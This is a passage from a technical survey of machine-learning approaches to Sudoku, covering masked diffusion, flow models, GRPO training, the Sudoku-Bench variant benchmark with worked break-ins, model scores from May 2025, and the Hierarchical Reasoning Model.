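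*Causal Language Modeling* is also known for its claim that the trained network keeps track of candidates. The abstract describes linear probing, which usually means training a small classifier on a network's internal activations, but the experiment is simpler and uses the network's output scores. If the solver has $k$ candidates left for a cell, the researchers make the model fill that cell, take its $k$ highest-scoring digits, and count how many are on the solver's list. The overlap averages 93.19% when 35 cells are filled and 99.37% when 75 are.

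The second number means little, because by then most cells have one candidate and the test only checks whether the model's first choice is right. The first is more interesting because training rewarded the model only for the correct digit, yet its next choices are mostly digits that the solver had not ruled out either. But the researchers measured this only on puzzles that the model solved, and they did not test whether the model uses its scores for the digits to decide which cell to fill next.

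In October 2026, *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* reported a smaller effect of filling order in GFlowNets, networks that learn to build an object piece by piece. At one point in training, the networks got 98.60% of digits correct with a solver's order, 96.46% row by row and 96.70% with a fixed random order. Networks that had to learn their own order settled on one that only partly matched the solver's.

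### Masked diffusion

The other approach uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a sequence instead of writing from left to right.

1. Take a solved puzzle, leave the givens visible, and hide a random selection of the other cells behind a mask symbol.
2. The network computes a probability for every digit in every hidden cell, using all the visible cells.
3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct digits more probable, then moves on to another puzzle and another random mask.
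4. To solve a new puzzle, start with every blank masked. Run the network, fill in some of the cells, and run it again on the fuller grid until no masks remain.

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, show that this training amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{M,\; i \in M} \frac{1}{\binom{L-1}{|M|-1}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x[M])\right],$$

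where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $x[M]$ is the sequence with the positions in $M$ masked. The sum runs over every possible mask. For a puzzle with 51 blanks, a left-to-right model has 51 prediction problems to learn. The masked model has one set of problems for each of about two quadrillion masks.

Many of these problems may be impossible to learn. Kim and colleagues consider data in which some tokens are random seeds and the rest are computed from the seeds by a simple formula. Predicting the results from the seeds is easy, but when a mask hides the seeds, the network has to work backwards from the results, which is a constraint satisfaction problem. They show that if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, no fast algorithm can do this for a certain range of masking rates.

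A solver can avoid the hard problems by choosing which cells to fill first. Ordinary masked diffusion fills cells in random order. Kim and colleagues used the network's probabilities to choose the next cells, which raised the solve rate from under 7% to almost 90%. They did not retrain the network, so the improvement came entirely from the order.

Every blank in a proper puzzle has exactly one correct digit, so a network that had learned every masking problem could fill the cells in any order. Any uncertainty about a cell comes from the network's own limits. Filling the easy cells first helps an imperfect network because it then has more digits to work from when it reaches the difficult ones.

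Citing the solver-order work, Kim and colleagues also say that their network beat autoregressive models that had seven times as many parameters and had trained on the right order. Their network's result of almost 90% is slightly higher than the 87.18% that Shah and colleagues reported without beam search, but lower than the 94.21% they reported with it.

Ye and colleagues had used an easy-first order the year before. They also gave more weight in training to the cells that the network found difficult. If $u$ is the loss on a cell, they multiply it by

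$$v = \alpha\,(1 - e^{-u})^{\beta},$$

which is close to zero when the network already gives the correct digit a high probability. Their diffusion model had six million parameters and solved all 1,000 of its test puzzles, while the autoregressive model in their headline comparison solved 20.7%. LLaMA, a general language model with 13 billion parameters, reached 32.9% after training on the same 100,000 puzzles.

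The test makes the diffusion model look better than it is, because the puzzles, from Park's Kaggle set, are easy and the autoregressive models had to write all 81 digits row by row. On a different collection, Shah and colleagues got 7.2% that way and 87.18% after changing the order. The 20.7% is therefore mostly evidence against writing the grid row by row and should not be taken as a limit on autoregressive models.

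It is also unclear how much of the perfect score came from filling the easy cells first. Ye and colleagues compare the two orders in a table, where the best setting's score rises from 85.6% with random filling to 91.5% with easy-first filling. The task is not named in the table, but 91.5% matches their Countdown score, so the comparison probably used Countdown rather than Sudoku. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of filling order.

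*DiBS* (2026) uses a diffusion model only to rank the candidates inside a conventional solver. Since the solver can still search every possibility, a bad ranking slows it down but cannot make the final answer wrong.

### Taking digits back

Even when it fills easy cells first, an ordinary masked diffusion model shares the other weakness of left-to-right writing, in that it cannot change a digit after filling a cell. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (Bai, Izermine and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways around this limit. Remasking reopens cells whose digits now look doubtful, while a flow language model does not commit to any digit until the end.

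A flow model stores a list of numbers for each cell, one number per possible token. The lists start as random noise. At each step the network looks at the whole grid and predicts probabilities $P_t$, and the current state $Z_t$ moves part of the way towards them:

$$\frac{dZ_t}{dt} = \frac{P_t - Z_t}{1-t}.$$

After the last step, the program reads off the highest number in each list.

Bai and colleagues trained models of about 87 million parameters each on a million puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set chosen to make solver programs backtrack. They tested every model on 1,000 other puzzles from the set and, without more training, on ordinary puzzles from the Kaggle collection that Shah and colleagues had used. Each entry below gives the solve rate on Sudoku-Extreme and then on Kaggle.

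| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 16 steps | 256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 19.1% / 27.1% | 21.7% / 29.5% | 40.0% / 45.0% | 47.6% / 53.3% |
| Masked diffusion, most certain cells first | 19.2% / 27.1% | 33.5% / 39.5% | 51.2% / 55.6% | 51.8% / 58.3% |
| Masked diffusion, doubtful cells reopened | 19.2% / 27.1% | 26.5% / 33.6% | 47.6% / 51.5% | 62.3% / 65.6% |
| Flow language model | 21.0% / 29.5% | 36.7% / 41.4% | 46.3% / 49.5% | 46.0% / 51.4% |

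The flow model has a small lead at one or two steps. At two steps, it solves five more puzzles per 1,000 on Sudoku-Extreme than another diffusion method, which solves 36.2%, and the two tie on Kaggle. The flow model's advantage is slightly larger than the step counts suggest, because the diffusion programs run the network one extra time at the end. From 16 steps onward, the flow model stops improving and the better diffusion methods overtake it.

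With 256 steps, filling the most certain cells first adds about four percentage points on Sudoku-Extreme, while reopening doubtful cells adds almost 15. This is probably because the puzzles force a solver to guess when no cell is safe to fill. Which cells are reopened also matters. ReMDM, another remasking method in the comparison, solved only 52.0% of the puzzles.

Random order also hurts performance far less here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even though these puzzles were chosen to be hard. The most likely reason is that a larger network with more training has learned more of the masking problems, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

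The best model scored 62.3% on Sudoku-Extreme but only 65.6% on the Kaggle puzzles, which should be much easier. Shah and colleagues' smaller model solved 94.21% of its Kaggle puzzles, although it had trained on that collection and its puzzles required no guessing. Training on hard puzzles apparently doesn't guarantee success on ordinary ones, even when the rules are the same.

One experiment in the paper examines why the flow model works. Partway through a puzzle, the model's state often still gives some weight to a second digit for a cell, like a person's pencil marks. Bai and colleagues took cells where the correct digit was in second place and deleted every digit except the leading one. The model then recovered fewer of those cells. Deleting only digits that the visible grid already ruled out did little harm, so the model was using the alternatives that the grid still allowed.

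### Reinforcement learning and the text of the grid

All the training so far relies on stored solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, which Sudoku provides cheaply. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same puzzle, a program gives each a reward $r_i$, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage

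$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

*Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (December 2025) applies GRPO to fill order. One reward is 1 for a completely correct grid and 0 for anything else. A second gives a numerical hint about the solver's order, and the experiment mixes the two in fixed proportions. It tests whether a model can learn a good order from a score alone, without the ordered sequences that Shah and colleagues supplied. An order reward is also useful because it can distinguish between two wrong answers.

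The chip company Cerebras used GRPO to train full language models that write out their reasoning. *From Zero to Sudoku Hero* (2025), the company's own account of the work, describes in unusual detail how the prompt presents the puzzle. Formats vary between papers. Ye and colleagues used a string of 81 digits with 0 for a blank, and Shah and colleagues used row, column and digit. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) puts each row of a 4×4 puzzle on its own line, so the top row of the example above would be "0 0 1 0".

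Cerebras gave models Sudoku puzzles as a plain grid, in a row-by-row format and as a markdown table. On 4×4 puzzles, the untrained base version of Qwen3-8B (an open model from Alibaba) did about equally well with the row and markdown formats but worse with the grid, mainly because it miscopied the givens and then solved the wrong puzzle. Whatever the format, the models tended to rewrite the puzzle as coordinates before working on it. Cerebras suspects the plain grid leads to worse results because it offers no consistent way to refer to a cell.

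Training on one format improved results on the others, which suggests that the model learned something about Sudoku as well as about the layout. GRPO on 4×4 puzzles raised the base model's average success rate from 14% to 97%. Before training, the model had solved 63% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, so training did more than make occasional successes reliable. Memorization could explain some of the 4×4 gain, because only 288 filled 4×4 grids exist. It cannot easily explain the rise from 3.3% to 23% on 9×9 puzzles, since Cerebras had not trained the model on any.

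When Cerebras continued training on 9×9 grids, the model improved on easy and medium puzzles but settled on a single strategy that failed on hard ones. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that receives the puzzle as an image. To address this, its method keeps choosing puzzles that the model solves some of the time, which also keeps the advantages in GRPO from vanishing.

Some gains on small puzzles come from learning the answer format. In *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion language model reached a correctness reward of 0.92 on 4×4 Sudoku within 1,000 training steps. The researchers credit this mainly to a penalty for writing any character other than 1, 2, 3 or 4. When they raised the answer limit from 128 to 256 tokens, every method they tested collapsed. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026)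 found that a written plan made a diffusion model worse at 4×4 Sudoku, because the plans were either too vague to use or so long that they took up space needed for the answer.

The rules stayed the same throughout this training, and the solver's order of filling cells gave the network much of its procedure. High scores on new puzzles therefore show that a language model can learn such a procedure from examples, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their model never had to invent a strategy. In a variant, an extra rule can change which cell is easiest to fill, and a standard Sudoku solver's moves don't reflect that change.

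## Sudoku-Bench and its rule variants, 2025

Sudoku-Bench is a set of 100 puzzles, 80 of them variants, for testing language models. Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese company, announced it in March 2025, and Seely and colleagues published scores for 13 models that May. The best model solved 14 puzzles.

Most of the variants come from a hobby community that grew quickly after early 2020, when web tools made it easy to draw puzzles with new rules. By May 2025, users of the website Logic Masters Germany had published more than 27,000 such puzzles.

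### Common variant rules

Most variants keep the row, column and box rules and add a few others that many puzzles share. Setters draw the extra clues on the grid as lines, dots and outlines.

| Rule | What the digits must satisfy | One consequence on a 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Killer cage | They all differ and add up to the printed total | A two-cell cage of 17 holds 8 and 9 |
| Thermometer | They rise from the bulb to the tip | On five cells, the bulb is at most 5 |
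| Arrow | The digits on the arrow add up to the digit in the circle | If two arrow cells share a box, the circle is at least 3 |
| White Kropki dot | The two neighbours satisfy $\lvert a-b \rvert = 1$ | A neighbour of 9 is 8 |
| Black Kropki dot | One neighbour is double the other | 5, 7 and 9 never touch one |
| Anti-knight | Cells a chess knight's move apart differ | 152 more pairs of cells must differ |
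| Renban line | They are consecutive, in any order, with no repeats | A five-cell line always contains 5 |
| Region sum line | They have the same total in each box the line crosses | A lone cell matching two cells in another box is at least 3 |

Small differences in the wording of a rule affect what a solver can deduce. The rules of *Hooks* (Wuschel, 2022) allow digits to repeat on an arrow if the other rules permit it, so an arrow that crosses from one box into another can contain two 1s. The rules of *The Knight's Battle Axe* (masetab, 2025) state that not every possible Kropki dot is marked, so a missing dot gives the solver no information. If every dot were marked, neighbouring cells without a dot could not contain consecutive digits.

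### Rules about rules

In some variants, the solver must work out what the clues mean. A setter called Lake made a puzzle in which every clue is "wrogn", meaning not completely correct. Lake's instructions keep the standard Sudoku rules and make only the clues false, although Seely and colleagues, apparently referring to this puzzle, mention in a caption puzzles that break all of those rules.

A false clue usually gives much less information than a true one. Of the 36 pairs of different digits, a true two-cell cage of 17 allows only 8 and 9, while a false one inside a box rules out only that pair. *False Arrows* (fredchen, 2025) uses a milder version, with arrows whose digits must not add up to the digit in the bulb.

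Other puzzles leave out part of a rule. A setter may say that all the cages have the same total without giving that total, or that a line is either a renban or a palindrome. One 9×9 puzzle in Sudoku-Bench has no boxes, and the solver must divide the grid into nine connected regions while filling it.

The puzzle "Mods" has circles, and a digit in a circle equals the number of circles that contain that digit. Three circles under this rule would have to hold either three 3s or one 1 and two 2s. In "Rat Run 7", the solver must find a rat's path through a maze with teleports and one-way doors. For any two neighbouring digits on the path, one must be a multiple of the other.

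### A break-in on an empty grid

A variant can have a unique solution with no givens, because the extra rules supply the missing information. Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, a log of the company's tests, includes an empty 4×4 puzzle with three region sum lines. They run through these cells:

- r1c1, r2c2, r3c1
- r1c3, r2c3, r3c2
- r2c4, r3c3, r4c2

The line in the top-left corner has two cells in one box and one in the next, so r1c1 + r2c2 = r3c1. Likewise, r1c3 + r2c3 = r3c2. The remaining line passes through three boxes with one cell in each, so r2c4, r3c3 and r4c2 are equal.

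No cell has a single candidate at the start, but two different digits add up to at least 3, so r3c1 and r3c2 must be 3 and 4 in some order. That leaves 1 or 2 for r4c2, and r2c4 has the same digit. The only available sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, so either r1c3 or r2c3 is 1. r2c4 is in the same box as those two cells, so it must be 2.

That is the break-in. Now r1c3 and r2c3 cannot include a 2, so they are 1 and 3, which makes r3c2 4 and r3c1 3. Elimination fills the rest:

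```
2 3 | 1 4
4 1 | 3 2
----+----
3 4 | 2 1
1 2 | 4 3
```

### The break-in of "Ascension"

Seely and colleagues use a 9×9 puzzle called "Ascension" to explain what they want models to find. It has no givens and only two extra rules, arrows and anti-knight. Wortmann (2024) published it as *Ascension (Antiknight Arrows)* on Logic Masters, where it has a difficulty of 2 out of 5 and 342 users have solved it.

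The diagram shows the five circles used in the break-in and the arrows attached to them. Capital letters mark the yellow, purple, green, blue and red circles, and small letters mark their arrow cells. Some circles have two arrows, and the digits on each arrow must add up to the circle's digit.

```
. . . | b b B | . . R
. . . | g . . | b . r
. . . | . g . | . b r
------+-------+------
p p P | . . G | . . .
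y . . | p . g | . . .
. y . | . p g | . . .
------+-------+------
. . Y | . . . | . . .
. . . | . . . | . . .
. . . | . . . | . . .
```

The digit in the green circle at r4c6 is still unknown, but it must appear somewhere in the top-middle box. It cannot go in column 6, in a cell a knight's move from r4c6, or on the circle's own arrow, where every digit is smaller than the circle's. Only r1c4 and r1c5 remain. The same reasoning works for three other circles.

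| Circle | Box to search | Same row or column | Knight's move away | On its own arrow | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, r7c3 | Middle left | r4c3, r5c3, r6c3 | r5c2, r6c1 | r5c1, r6c2 | r4c1, r4c2 |
| Purple, r4c3 | Centre | r4c4, r4c5, r4c6 | r5c5, r6c4 | r5c4, r6c5 | r5c6, r6c6 |
| Green, r4c6 | Top middle | r1c6, r2c6, r3c6 | r2c5, r3c4 | r2c4, r3c5 | r1c4, r1c5 |
| Blue, r1c6 | Top right | r1c7, r1c8, r1c9 | r2c8, r3c7 | r2c7, r3c8 | r2c9, r3c9 |

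In every row of the table, the two cells left over form an arrow of the next circle. Green's digit, for example, is one of the two digits that add up to blue, so green is smaller than blue. Together the four rows give

$$Y < P < G < B < R.$$

One of the two digits that add up to purple is the yellow digit, and yellow is itself the sum of r5c1 and r6c2. If $a$ is the other digit on purple's arrow,

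$$P = Y + a = r_5c_1 + r_6c_2 + a.$$

All three digits on the right are in the middle-left box, so they must differ and sum to at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Green, blue and red must all be larger than purple, so purple is also at most 6. Purple is therefore 6, green 7, blue 8 and red 9.

The box rule is essential here because the arrows alone would allow three 1s, and purple could then be as low as 3. Seely and colleagues mention only a sum of three Sudoku digits and don't state this condition. They also write that r4c6 must be 6, but r4c6 is the green cell in their own account. The 6 belongs in r4c3, and r4c6 is 7.

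The four digits determine more of the grid. The pair r5c6 and r6c6 must contain a 6 and add up to 7, so its other digit is 1. Likewise, r1c4 and r1c5 hold 7 and 1, and r2c9 and r3c9 hold 8 and 1. Yellow is 4 or 5, because a yellow 3 would put two 3s in row 4.

In a video of the solve, an expert found the break-in after about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle after about 35.

### The argument that variants resist memorization

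Sakana AI makes two arguments. First, some puzzles have rules that a solver has never met, so the solver must understand the rules and decide on an approach before placing a digit. The company contrasts this with chess and Go, where the rules never change. Second, familiar rules can interact in an unfamiliar way. The main evidence for this is "Ascension", whose two extra rules are both common. One solver on Wortmann's page praised its break-in as a completely new idea, as far as he could see.

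The individual steps are less new. Looking for the places where a digit can go in a box is the hidden single technique, applied here to a digit whose value the solver doesn't know yet. Finding the smallest possible sum of three digits is routine in killer cages. To solve "Ascension", the solver must notice that these steps link five circles. It seems fair to call this an insight, though a solver who has practised on thousands of variants will find it more easily.

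The argument also concerns solving methods, so it doesn't rule out a model memorizing answers. "Ascension" had been online for seven months when the paper appeared, and a video of someone solving it was public. Sudoku-Bench is a fixed set of handmade puzzles that are difficult to disguise. Relabelling digits would make the sums in "Ascension" wrong, and swapping rows would change which cells are a knight's move apart. A tester could rotate or reflect the grid, but that gives only eight versions, far fewer than a standard puzzle has.

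A correct grid also does not prove that the solver found the break-in. The benchmark grades only the digits, and a long and careful enough search would also solve "Ascension". Seely and colleagues reply that the search space of a puzzle with few or no givens is too large for early guessing to work. That is reasonable for a model that writes out each guess in words, but it means the test partly measures how much searching a model can do.

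### The puzzles and the two tests

The core set has 15 puzzles at 4×4, 15 at 6×6 and 70 at 9×9. Simon Anthony and Mark Goodliffe, who host the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic, chose 50 of the 9×9 puzzles. The other 20 are difficult standard Sudokus from Nikoli. Puzzles are rated from one to five stars, and a person can need hours of analysis to enter the first digit in a five-star puzzle. Seely and colleagues included the 4×4 grids partly so that small models could solve some of the puzzles.

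Models receive each puzzle as text that gives the rules, the starting grid and a list of visual elements with their coordinates, such as a line through r1c1, r2c2 and r3c1. The text lists a thermometer's bulb and line separately, so the model has to infer from the coordinates that they belong together.

The researchers chose text because most of the models they tried, including OpenAI's o3, had trouble converting pictures of 9×9 variants into accurate coordinates. With images, a wrong answer could simply mean that the model had misread the grid. However, lists of coordinates obscure the symmetry and line shapes that many break-ins depend on, which a person would notice at a glance in a picture.

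Seely and colleagues tested the models in two modes. In single-shot mode, the model gives the whole solution in one response. In multi-step mode, it must commit to at least one digit per turn and then receives the updated grid. The model may backtrack freely while reasoning, but it cannot take back a committed digit, and the first wrong one ends the run. To save space, the program keeps the original instructions and only the model's last five responses in the conversation. The models could not use code or a solver in either mode, and each attempted each puzzle once.

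In the March announcement, Sakana AI also tested models on partly completed puzzles, and some models finished them reasonably well. When the same models started from the original grids, even the most advanced ones placed less than one correct digit on average. This is consistent with the idea that the break-in is the main obstacle, but partly completed puzzles also take fewer steps to finish, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the break-in.

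### Extra puzzles and human solutions

Two larger collections accompany the core set. One, nikoli_100, contains 100 handmade standard Sudokus, including the 20 in the benchmark. Sakana AI asked Nikoli for them because it thinks handmade puzzles require more varied reasoning than computer-generated ones. In *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, Karasawa and Ichikawa later used only this collection to compare language models with a small recurrent network.

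The other collection, called ctc, has 2,565 variants that the Cracking the Cryptic hosts have solved on video. Nobody has checked its text descriptions by hand, and some puzzles are ambiguous without a screenshot. A researcher who uses ctc as a test would therefore have to check that any puzzle a model failed was solvable from its description.

Sakana AI also released a record of how the hosts, Anthony and Goodliffe, solve puzzles. It covers more than 2,500 videos and 2,000 hours, with about ten million transcribed words and two million actions, such as entering a digit or colouring a cell. Both hosts have represented the United Kingdom at world puzzle championships. They explain each deduction aloud as they make it, and a typical solve takes them about an hour.

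Sakana AI wants researchers to train models on this material. Most text on the internet gives the result of someone's reasoning and leaves out many of the steps, whereas the hosts say the steps aloud, including their false starts. The record of their actions comes from a model that Sakana AI trained on simulated solves to recognise actions in the video frames, so it can contain errors that the hosts did not make.

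The software connects to SudokuPad, the application the hosts use, so a model can colour cells and write candidates in them as a person would. The May tests did not use these features.

### Two attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro

Seely and colleagues compare two attempts by a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at "Ascension" and one at a 6×6 puzzle called "Sumthings".

On "Ascension", Gemini interpreted the rules and arrows correctly and found that r4c3 is a knight's move from both cells of green's diagonal arrow. But it concluded only that r4c3 and r4c6 must differ, which was already certain because they share a row. The useful step was to work out where the digit in r4c3 could go in the centre box, and the trace shows no sign that Gemini tried this.

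Gemini then checked which cells could be 9. It found no contradiction in placing a 9 in r1c9, the red circle, and wrote that the value was possible. A few steps later, however, its list of conclusions included that r1c9 was not 9. The break-in forces a 9 in that cell, so Gemini had ruled out the correct solution.

After that, Gemini guessed. It tried 3 and then 4 in r4c3 and correctly rejected both, but its search was incomplete. For r4c3 = 3, it tried only one order for the 1 and 2 on the arrow. It rejected 4 on the grounds that two 3s shared row 6. One of them was actually in row 5, but they shared a box, so the contradiction was real. Gemini eventually gave a wrong solution.

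In the puzzle "Sumthings", region borders divide each line into segments with equal sums. One line has a segment of two cells and another of four. In a 6×6 puzzle, two different digits add up to at most 11 and four different digits to at least 10, so the common sum is 10 or 11. Gemini found the same two possibilities for another line.

Gemini next worked out that a two-cell segment of one line and a four-cell segment of the other had no digit in common, and compared them. It listed the four combinations of sums, rejected two because a digit was missing, and searched the other two to find the correct grid. It could have ruled out the same two combinations more quickly, because the six cells together contain every digit from 1 to 6. These digits add up to 21, so one line must have a sum of 10 and the other 11.

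Seely and colleagues present this as a success for narrowing the possibilities and then searching. But the narrowing was real deduction, and it used the same kind of minimum-sum argument as "Ascension". The main difference is that a solver can find the limits in "Sumthings" by examining one line at a time, but must link circles in five different boxes to find the limit in "Ascension". Two examples from one model are too few to establish how often this difference decides whether a model succeeds.

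### The scores in May 2025

The table gives the solve rates of the ten models that solved at least one puzzle. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick solved none in either mode. Later models have surpassed these scores.

| Model | Single-shot 4×4 | Single-shot 6×6 | Single-shot 9×9 | Single-shot, all 100 | Multi-step 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 73.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14% | 60.0% |
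| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 60.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 53.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 13.3% |

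OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved 11 of the 4×4 puzzles, one 6×6 and two 9×9. The drop with size is far too large to be due to chance. Its two 9×9 solutions were the only successes in 910 single-shot attempts at that size across all 13 models.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. With 15 puzzles, each one counts for 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 48% to 89% for o3-mini-high, which scored 73.3%, and roughly 36% to 80% for Gemini, which scored 60%. Even over all 100 puzzles, the two models' scores of 14% and 11% are too close to rank them. The models were also run only once, and a second run might have produced different answers to the same puzzles.

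The overall score depends heavily on the mix of grid sizes. Of the 71 correct solutions behind the single-shot column, 66 are for 4×4 grids, which make up 15% of the benchmark. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 6% by solving six puzzles, all of them 4×4.

The published table also combines the 9×9 results for 50 variants and 20 standard Sudokus. Every model except o3-mini-high failed all 20 standard puzzles in single-shot mode, so unfamiliar rules cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

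### Comparing single-shot and multi-step results

Seely and colleagues' table shows fewer correct solutions on smaller puzzles in multi-step mode than in single-shot mode, although they write that feedback in multi-step mode slightly improved results. At 4×4, four models did better in multi-step mode, five did worse and four did the same. Altogether, the models solved 60 of these puzzles in multi-step mode and 66 in single-shot mode. At 6×6, they solved none in multi-step mode and three in single-shot mode.

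The Sudoku-Bench paper also argues that because the two modes gave similar results, the main difficulty must be finding the first breakthrough. But in multi-step mode, seeing the updated grid should help a model keep track of its digits, while the model also has to commit to digits early, loses its older responses, and fails the attempt after a single mistake. These effects could cancel out, so the results could be similar even if keeping track of the grid were a serious problem. Because of the cost, there are no 9×9 multi-step results for o3-mini-high or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the comparison at that size also leaves out the only model that had solved any 9×9 puzzles.

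The number of correct digits placed before a run ended is better evidence. On 6×6 puzzles, no model averaged more than 1.1 correct digits. A program placing one random digit per turn on an empty 6×6 grid would average about 0.2 before its first mistake, the same as GPT-4.1's score. Most models failed at or near the start, where the break-in should be.

Some of the low counts reflect caution. In Sakana AI's log of o3-mini-high's multi-step runs, the model declined to place any digit on three 6×6 puzzles because it considered no digit certain. The program recorded an invalid action and ended the run. The paper does not describe this outcome. On one of these puzzles, which had the anti-knight rule, the model wrote that the rule could not eliminate anything while the grid was empty. "Ascension" is a counterexample, since its break-in uses the knight's move before the solver knows any digit.

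In another set of runs in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, a model did the opposite, usually answering with a digit and no explanation. On one 6×6 puzzle it placed a correct 6, then a wrong 1, and the run ended with one correct placement. The model that had declined to guess on the same puzzle scored zero.

Both models solved the empty 4×4 puzzle with three region sum lines. The model that wrote little took five turns and started with r2c4 = 2, the digit that the break-in gives. It may have found the deduction, but we can't tell because it gave only the digit. o3-mini-high gave the whole grid at once, then explained it by picking sums that worked. It called 1 + 3 = 4 a natural choice without ruling out the alternative. It received full marks because the grid was correct, even though its argument was incomplete.

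### How the models failed

Seely and colleagues sorted the failed single-shot responses into five categories:

- Incorrect solution: the model confidently gave a wrong grid. This was the most common failure.
- Surrender: the model explicitly gave up.
- Missing information: the model wrongly claimed that the puzzle or its givens were incomplete.
- Claimed contradiction: the model wrongly claimed that the rules conflicted.
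- No reasoning trace: the response contained no reasoning to classify.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned the categories to all responses that contained reasoning, and the paper does not mention a person checking the labels. The labels also describe how a response ended, not where the reasoning went wrong. For example, Gemini's attempt at "Ascension" would count as an incorrect solution, although the decisive error came much earlier, when Gemini ruled out 9 in r1c9.

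Models may claim that information is missing because they apply what they have learned about standard Sudokus to the variants. A standard 9×9 Sudoku needs at least 17 givens to have a unique solution, but many variants have none. Without the extra rules, an empty grid would have many solutions. Seely and colleagues suspect that this is the cause, because variants are much rarer than standard Sudokus in training data.

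In its March announcement, Sakana AI had emphasised a different problem. It described models that placed digits in a series of locally sensible steps, reached a contradiction near the end, and then either presented an almost correct grid or declared the puzzle impossible. These models failed to keep a long solution consistent, which can happen even after a model finds the break-in. Both explanations could be true, and the five categories cannot distinguish between them because either failure could end in a wrong grid.

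### Why the models had no tools

A model that can use tools could write a program to solve many of these puzzles. "Ascension", for example, adds little to the standard constraint satisfaction problem. The anti-knight rule adds more pairs of cells that must differ, and each arrow adds one equation. A constraint solver can then find the grid without deriving that the five circles form a rising chain.

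Seely and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test whether a model can find the break-in. They accept that code would easily solve "Ascension" by a route its setter did not intend. This is a sound choice of what to measure, but it limits what the scores mean. A model that failed a puzzle in May 2025 could not solve it in its own text, but might have solved it with a few lines of code.

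How much code would help depends on the puzzle. Standard Sudokus are trivial for a solver program. Variants built only from common rules such as arrows and cages are also easy, because each rule translates directly into a condition on the digits. Puzzles such as "Rat Run 7" are harder to translate into code, because the programmer must first work out what the maze, teleports and doors allow. The path that determines which digits to compare is also unknown.

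In March, Sakana AI claimed that the most challenging variants defy search algorithms. The May paper describes the difficulty more precisely as turning the rules into a form that a program can search. Seely and colleagues consider this translation worth testing in its own right and suggest a separate track that allows tools, possibly with different puzzles.

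## Small recurrent networks and the claim that language models score zero, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, a month after the Sudoku-Bench scores came out, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a 27-million-parameter network that solved 55% of a set of very hard standard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 puzzles. Three well-known language models solved none of the test puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took this gap as evidence that language models have the wrong architecture for reasoning, and other researchers and companies have repeated the zero score ever since. The 55% result has held up well under outside checks, but the conclusion about language models has much weaker support.

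### A test set chosen for backtracking

Wang and colleagues thought the usual test sets (Park's Kaggle puzzles and the 17-given collections) were too easy, so they combined about 1.15 million puzzles from such easy sources with about 3.10 million that Sudoku enthusiasts had collected for being exceptionally hard. They set aside a tenth of the puzzles for testing and made sure no test puzzle was a relabelled or rearranged copy of a training puzzle.

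The training pool, Sudoku-Extreme-Full, has 3.83 million puzzles. The standard benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, allows only 1,000 of them for training and tests on about 423,000 puzzles.

To measure difficulty, the researchers counted how often tdoku, a fast solver program, had to undo a guess. It averaged 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for the handmade puzzles in Sudoku-Bench. Pelánek found that counts of this kind predict human solving time poorly, so "extreme" here refers to the work a search program does, not to difficulty for people or a low number of givens. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes the set as 17-given puzzles, but Karasawa and Ichikawa counted an average of 55.79 blanks, which leaves about 25 givens.

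The average of 22 also covers a mix of easy and hard puzzles, with 27% of the combined set coming from the easy sources. If the test set has the same proportions, a network could score 27% by solving only the easy puzzles. A network that solved all the easy ones and scored 55% would have solved about 38% of the rest.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) reads the whole grid as 81 symbols and outputs a digit for every cell at once. In between, it writes nothing. It repeatedly updates two hidden states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, using two small transformer modules:

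$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L),$$

where $x$ is an encoding of the puzzle. The low-level module $f_L$ runs twice, then the high-level module $f_H$ runs once, and the network repeats this sequence. These six updates make up one segment. At the end of a segment, the network can read a complete grid from $z_H$ and then start another segment from the same states, up to a total of 16. Each module has four layers, so 16 segments give the computation a depth of 384 layers.

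Wang and colleagues took the two speeds from neuroscience, with the slow module meant for planning and the fast one for detail. They also used two speeds because a network that keeps applying the same update tends to settle, after which further steps change nothing. In HRM, once the fast module settles, the slow module changes the fast module's context, which starts a new round of computation.

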